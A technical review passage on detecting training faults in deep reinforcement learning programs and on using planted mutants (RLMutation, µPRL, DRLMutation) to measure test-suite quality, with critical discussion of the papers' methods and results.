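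Gou and Lu detected the fault with a step ledger, which records each step at both the environment and the trainer and compares the two records. It caught the fault in all 585 faulty runs where they used it, identified the step where each began, and raised no alarms on 81 runs without such a fault. On Pendulum it added a median of 3% to training time. The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because Gou and Lu define these faults as differences between the two records. The useful findings are that the check adds little training time and that reward curves are a poor substitute for it. RLExplorer's checks for infinite or out-of-range values would not help much either, since an observation that is one step old has ordinary values.

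Most of these faults did little harm to the finished agent. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both reward checks, 723 produced agents that scored within the normal range for fault-free runs or better. However, Gou and Lu used only one training algorithm and only simulated tasks with frequent rewards, and they warn that the same faults might do more damage in other settings.

A step ledger cannot detect a mistake inside the environment, because both records will then contain the same wrong value. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) addresses that case by comparing a simulator's behaviour with its specification. For a simulated robot arm, the method reported that the length ratio of the arm's two segments was 1.3 instead of 1.1, so the developer knew which number to correct.

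### Language models as debuggers

No one appears to have published a test of language models on the faults that DRLinter and RLExplorer look for. The closest published work is on reward functions, training settings and ordinary deep learning code. Current coding agents can handle much harder tasks than spotting a missing exploration rule, so they would probably do well on the simpler faults.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines reward functions written by a language model for agents in small grid worlds. The most common mistakes in the first attempts were giving too much extra reward and misunderstanding the environment or its programming interface. The model then, in effect, debugged its own code by revising the reward functions in response to measurements from training, the kind of information that RLExplorer gives a person. These revisions raised performance from 2.3% to 97.6% on a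 task with a key and a locked door, and from 31.2% to 86.7% on another, though results varied a lot between random seeds.

In *LLMZero* (2026), language-model agents read measurements from reinforcement learning runs, including how random the policy is and how quickly it is changing. They judge whether training is healthy and choose new settings. The agents consider several signals together instead of using fixed limits, as RLExplorer does. Unlike RLExplorer's warnings, this approach carries the risk that better settings will make a faulty program train more smoothly without removing the fault.

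For ordinary deep learning, *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) tested language models on finding and repairing faults, including a missing activation function, the kind of fault both tools overlooked in the Pong program. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, a set of tasks in which a model receives a complete code repository with one training bug that raises no error. In one example, a pass through the training data finishes without processing any batches. The model has to reproduce the bug, repair it and run a command that demonstrates the repair. A hidden test then checks the result.

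Researchers also have trouble reproducing bugs, as the RLExplorer study shows: its 426 posts yielded only 11 usable programs. *RepGen* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2026) uses a language model to write a script that reproduces a deep learning bug, based on the bug report and the project's code. It reproduced 85 of 106 real bugs. A similar tool for deep RL could produce much larger test sets than anyone has used so far.

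Old Stack Overflow posts would be a poor test for language models, which may have seen the faulty programs and the accepted answers in training. Planting new faults in working programs would test the models more fairly.

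## Can deliberately planted faults measure how well an agent has been tested?

Planted faults can also show how good a set of tests is. An agent that passes every test may be good, or the tests may be too easy. Mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s, helps to tell which. A tool plants a fault in the program, runs the tests again and records whether any of them fails.

Suppose a shop's program gives a discount to customers aged 65 or over, using the condition `age >= 65`. A mutation operator, a rule for planting one kind of fault, replaces `>=` with `>` to create a faulty version called a mutant. Tests with customers aged 30 and 80 pass on both versions, so the mutant survives. A test with a customer aged exactly 65 fails on the mutant, which kills it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Testers rely on simple faults like this one because of the coupling effect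 hypothesis, which holds that tests that catch all the simple faults will also catch most complex ones.

The shop's original program gives the same answer every time, so a single different answer is enough to kill a mutant. In deep RL, two healthy agents trained with different random seeds can also behave differently. RLMutation, the framework by Tambon and colleagues, therefore compares a group of mutants with a group of healthy agents. Instead of a conventional test, it uses a test environment in which both groups play and earn rewards.

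### The 11 operators

| Level | Operator | What goes wrong in training | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Reward noise | Random noise changes the reward | Faulty sensors, environment bugs or attacks |
| Environment | Mangled | The agent receives a random next state and an unrelated random reward | Same |
| Environment | Random | The next state and reward belong together, but come from some other step | Same |
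| Environment | Repeat | The agent receives the previous state and reward again | Same |
| Agent | No discount factor | Later rewards count as much as immediate ones | Taxonomy: wrong network update |
| Agent | Missing terminal state | The program does not register the end of an episode | Taxonomy: missing terminal state |
| Agent | No reverse | The program processes rewards in the wrong order when it calculates returns | Taxonomy: wrong update rule |
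| Agent | Missing state update | The agent keeps seeing the same state | Taxonomy: missing stepping the environment |
| Agent | Incorrect loss function | The program miscalculates the network's error | Taxonomy: wrong update rule |
| Policy | Activation change | The policy network uses a different activation function | Earlier tool for deep learning |
| Policy | Optimizer change | A different method adjusts the weights | Earlier tool for deep learning |

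Only the five agent-level operators come from the taxonomy by Nikanjam and colleagues, and they cover four of its 11 fault types. None of them removes exploration, although missing exploration caused the CartPole agent to get stuck. Tambon and colleagues left out changes to the exploration rate $\epsilon$ because such changes apply only to some algorithms, such as DQN. The policy-level operators come from *DeepCrime*, a tool by Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella that has 35 operators for ordinary deep learning.

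Tambon and colleagues planted these faults in programs for CartPole and LunarLander, using three algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN). They applied the environment-level faults at every step of training and tried two activation functions. This makes 68 combinations of fault, algorithm and environment, excluding the cases that don't apply to DQN. They trained 20 agents for each combination, a total of 1,360 mutants in addition to the healthy agents.

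### Three definitions of "killed"

The simplest definition of killing a mutant compares average rewards. Lu, Sun and Sun proposed in 2022 that a test kills a mutant if the mutant's average reward, divided by a healthy agent's, falls below a threshold. Tambon and colleagues adapted this to 20 pairs of agents. In their version, the test environment kills the mutant if the ratio is below 0.9 in at least 80% of the pairs.

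Their second definition, borrowed from DeepCrime, is a statistical test on the rewards of the two groups. It requires a p-value below 0.05, an effect size (Cohen's $d$, the difference between the means in standard deviations) of at least 0.5, and a statistical power of at least 0.8. The power requirement is the hardest to meet. With 20 agents per group, a standard power calculation reaches 0.8 only when $d$ is about 0.9. For DQN on CartPole, this means mutants would have to score about 130 points lower on average than healthy agents, assuming both groups' scores vary equally.

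The third definition looks at whole distributions of rewards, so that a few very bad mutants can count even if the averages are close:

1. Take samples of 10 healthy agents and measure the distance between their reward distributions.
2. Take samples of 10 healthy agents and 10 mutants and measure the distance between theirs.
3. Repeat both steps, then apply the statistical test from the second definition to the two sets of distances.

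The distance is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The paper prints it as

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\lVert P - Q \rVert_2$$

but the standard definition has square roots inside:

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\lVert \sqrt{P} - \sqrt{Q} \rVert_2$$

The printed formula can give the wrong distance. Suppose half the healthy agents score in one band and half in another, while the mutants split evenly between two other bands. The distributions do not overlap, so the distance should be 1. The standard formula gives 1, but the printed one gives about 0.71. This is probably a mistake in the text, and it would affect the results only if the code contained it too.

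### How the verdict changes

The choice of definition changes the verdict on many mutants. In the original environments, the ratio kills 44 of the 68 combinations, the test on rewards 49 and the test on distances 57. Three of them show why:

| Combination | Pairs with a ratio below 0.9 | Ratio | Test on rewards | Test on distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, A2C, reward noise | 25% | Survives | Killed | Killed |
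| LunarLander, PPO, missing terminal state | 5% | Survives | Survives | Killed |
| LunarLander, DQN, reward noise | 60% | Survives | Survives | Survives |

Every healthy A2C agent reaches the maximum of 500 on CartPole, so the 25% means that five of the 20 mutants averaged below 450. That is too few for the ratio rule, but a statistical test still detects the difference because the healthy agents' scores do not vary.

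The LunarLander mutant trained with PPO is much closer to healthy, with only one pair in 20 below the threshold. The distance test kills this mutant, which Tambon and colleagues count as a success. But killing more mutants is an improvement only if the additional kills are correct. All the healthy samples come from the same 20 agents, so they may resemble one another more than they would resemble a new batch of healthy agents. Running the test on a second healthy batch would show how often it "kills" agents with no fault, but Tambon and colleagues do not report such a check.

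For DQN with noisy rewards, the team attributes the mutant's survival to a weakness in the distance test, since 60% of the pairs had a low ratio. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because healthy DQN agents vary so much on LunarLander that, if their scores are roughly normally distributed, one would score below 90% of another in more than 40% of pairs. The noise may have done little harm, but 20 agents are too few to tell.

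A mistake in RLMutation also changed one result. After publication, the team found that its "no discount factor" fault for DQN inverted the end-of-episode flag, so the learning target ignored future rewards at every step except the last. With the intended, milder fault, the share of low ratios on CartPole fell from 100% to 55%, and the ratio rule no longer killed the mutant, though both statistical tests still did.

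### Searching for harder environments

One environment provides very few tests, so RLMutation creates more by changing the masses of the cart and pole in CartPole, and the gravity and side-engine power in LunarLander. Small changes would probably give the same test results as the original environment, and extreme ones might make every agent fail, so the tool searches for settings in between, at the limit of what healthy agents can handle.

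It finds them by binary search. Suppose the cart's mass is normally 1 and may rise to 20. If healthy agents score differently at 20 than at 1, the tool tries the midpoint, 10.5. If they score as usual there, the edge must lie between 10.5 and 20, so it tries 15.25. It continues until the interval is small enough. It does the same for the other setting and then searches between the points it has found. The search uses only healthy agents, which saves a lot of computation, but it cannot guarantee that the resulting environments will expose faults.

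This gave four test environments for each algorithm on CartPole and between six and nine on LunarLander. Some mutants were trivial, meaning every test environment killed them. The number of such faults is given as five in the paper's text, but six are listed there: incorrect loss function, missing state update, no reverse, a change of optimizer, mangled and random. The results support six. These faults are so destructive that almost any test would detect them, and Tambon and colleagues suggest ignoring them.

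The effect of the missing terminal state fault depends much more on the algorithm. With DQN on CartPole, all 20 mutants scored below 90% of the healthy agents they were paired with, as expected if the fault makes dropping the pole look as good as balancing it. With PPO and A2C, only one pair in 20 showed such a drop.

The test environments that kill a mutant can also hint at its fault. When the team changed PPO's activation function on LunarLander, environments with weaker gravity killed the mutant and those with stronger gravity did not. A developer who saw this pattern in an agent with an unknown fault could check the activation function first, although one example is not enough to establish a method for finding faults.

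### Combining two faults

A higher-order mutant contains two or more planted faults. Two faults can partly hide each other, so the combination may be harder to detect than either alone. Tambon and colleagues paired faults that some test environments killed and others did not, then trained new agents with both faults in each pair.

Let $T_A$ and $T_B$ be the sets of test environments that kill mutants A and B, and $T_{AB}$ the set that kills their combination. The combination is subsuming if

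$$|T_{AB}| < |T_A \cup T_B|$$

and strongly subsuming if every environment in $T_{AB}$ is also in both $T_A$ and $T_B$. Suppose environments 1, 2 and 3 kill A, and environments 2, 3 and 4 kill B. Some possible results are:

| Environments that kill the combination | Type |
|---|---|
| 2 | Strongly subsuming |
| 1 and 2 | Weakly subsuming |
| 1, 2 and 4 | Weakly subsuming |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Not subsuming |

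A strongly subsuming mutant is useful because any test that kills it also kills both of its parts, so one mutant can replace two.

Tambon and colleagues obtained 12 combinations of faults with the test on rewards. Six were subsuming, two of them strongly. They obtained 23 with the test on distances, of which 16 (about 70%) were subsuming, all weakly. All 23 were on LunarLander, because nearly all the individual faults on CartPole were trivial under the distance test, which left too few to combine.

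The paper concludes that subsuming combinations are harder to kill than their parts, but this is certain only for the two strong types. In the invented example, three environments kill the combination in the third row, as many as kill A or B alone. It still counts as subsuming because four environments kill at least one of A and B.

### µPRL's challenge

Mutants that every test kills cannot distinguish good tests from bad ones. Thomas and colleagues therefore judge mutants by their sensitivity, which compares the mutation scores of a strong and a weak set of tests:

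$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{MS_{\text{strong}} - MS_{\text{weak}}}{MS_{\text{strong}}}$$

The sensitivity is 0.33 if the weak tests kill 50% of the mutants and the strong ones kill 75%, and 0 if the weak tests kill at least as many as the strong ones.

The µPRL tool has eight operators that change training settings, such as the discount factor, by varying amounts. For each operator, it picks the value closest to the original that still produces a detectable but non-trivial mutant. This favours subtle faults, which is an advantage over planting a fault at full strength.

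A test in µPRL is a configuration from which an episode starts. For the weak set, Thomas and colleagues generated 200 configurations at random and kept the 50 that a healthy agent handled most comfortably. In CartPole, these were the ones where the agent kept the cart and pole furthest from the limits that end an episode. For the strong set, they trained a neural network for each selected mutant to predict where the mutant would fail, and used the network to choose 100 configurations. The strong set is also twice as large, which may account for part of its advantage.

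They then ran both sets on RLMutation's mutants. Four pairings of environment and algorithm were common to the two tools:

| Pairing | RLMutation, weak score | RLMutation, strong score | RLMutation, sensitivity | µPRL, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CartPole, PPO | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

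µPRL comes out ahead in all four. On CartPole its own sensitivity is low too, and Thomas and colleagues explain that the healthy DQN agent is so weak that even easy tests kill its mutants.

### Was the comparison even?

The comparison between µPRL and RLMutation was uneven in several ways. The strong tests were chosen by networks trained to predict where µPRL's mutants fail, and no networks were trained on RLMutation's mutants. On LunarLander with DQN, the supposedly strong tests killed fewer of RLMutation's mutants than the weak ones did.

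However, better strong tests could not have helped RLMutation much. No mutation score can exceed 1, so sensitivity is at most 1 minus the weak score. For RLMutation's mutants, the maximum sensitivities are 0.10, 0.08, 0 and 0.17 in table order, all below µPRL's results.

The treatment of trivial mutants makes more difference. µPRL excludes them before calculating its scores, while the comparison used all of RLMutation's killable mutants. Suppose that for PPO these were the eight that the test on rewards killed in the original environment, and that the weak tests always kill the six trivial ones. The weak score for the other two would then be about 0.32 on LunarLander and 0.68 on CartPole, which would raise RLMutation's ceilings to 0.68 and 0.32. RLMutation still could not match µPRL's 0.90 on LunarLander, but it could exceed µPRL's 0.18 on CartPole. µPRL's lead therefore looks solid on LunarLander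 but could disappear on CartPole.

The comparison also left out the kind of test RLMutation used, which alters the environment, for example with a heavier pole or weaker gravity. A different starting position is a much smaller change. In RLMutation's experiments, several faults were caught in some altered environments and missed in others, so its mutants can distinguish between tests of that kind. The two tools also used different rules to decide whether a mutant had been killed. RLMutation's own rule was applied to its mutants, and Fisher's test, a statistical test for counts, was applied to µPRL's. When Thomas and colleagues recalculated their verdicts on about 1,700 mutants with another statistical method, 12% changed.

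A high sensitivity score can make a set of mutants look better than it is. For agents trained with the SAC algorithm on Humanoid, a simulated walking body, the weak tests killed none of µPRL's mutants and the strong tests killed only 17% on average, but the average sensitivity was still a perfect 1.0.

The strong tests may also be weaker than they could be. *DreamTest* (2026), which introduces a newer way to predict where agents fail, warns that failures recorded during training can be out of date because the finished agent may handle those situations well. This may also be true for µPRL's predictors, since they learn from training configurations.

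### More operators and cheaper mutants

RLMutation and µPRL both start from faults that developers have reported. *Would your tests catch a real bug in a reinforcement-learning agent?* (2025), by the µPRL researchers, argues that mutation testing works only if the planted faults resemble real ones. In *DRLMutation*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) derived faults more systematically, by combining the things a fault could affect with ways of changing them and ways of injecting the change. They kept 107 applicable operators, which alter either the training process or the finished agent's model.

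Li and colleagues tried the operators on five environments, including Breakout and the driving simulator CARLA. Most of the operators could impair the agent's decisions without disturbing normal training. A developer watching the training run would see nothing wrong, which makes these faults interesting for evaluating test suites. The drawback of such a broad set of operators is that a mutant may represent a mistake nobody makes, and missing it may not make a test suite any worse.

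Changing a finished model also avoids a lot of retraining when each fault needs 20 agents. For ordinary deep learning, *MuFF* (2025) reports that mutants made after training can still be sensitive to test quality. However, they cannot reproduce every effect of a training fault. For example, changing a few weights would only roughly imitate the gaps in experience of an agent that never explored.

### Faults that averages hide

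RLMutation's three definitions all depend on reward, which can be a poor guide to failure. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) point out in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that reward-guided methods struggle to find a well-trained agent's critical failures because its rewards generally stay high. They direct testing towards more difficult tasks instead. Similarly, a comparison of average rewards could miss a mutant that fails badly in one rare situation.

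*Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) precisely defines a similar problem for language-model agents. It plants faults in an airline service agent, for example by deleting the rule on cancellations within 24 hours or removing the tool that cancels a booking. A set of tests detects a fault if the agent's pass rate falls by more than 10 percentage points and the drop is statistically significant. But a fault can change the result only in scenarios that involve the faulty part of the agent. If four of 50 scenarios involve cancellations, the pass rate can fall by at most eight points, so the tests would not count as detecting the fault even if all four failed. Measuring the drop over only the relevant scenarios avoids this problem.

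He, Shi and colleagues (2026) use no planted faults in *Learning from the Test*. They train a challenger on the records from testing an agent, then look for starting states from which the challenger earns more reward than the agent. They found an average of 2,518 such cases in each of five environments. They counted any higher reward, however small, so many of these cases may be unimportant. The method shows where an agent could do better but, unlike mutation testing, does not measure what the existing tests would miss.
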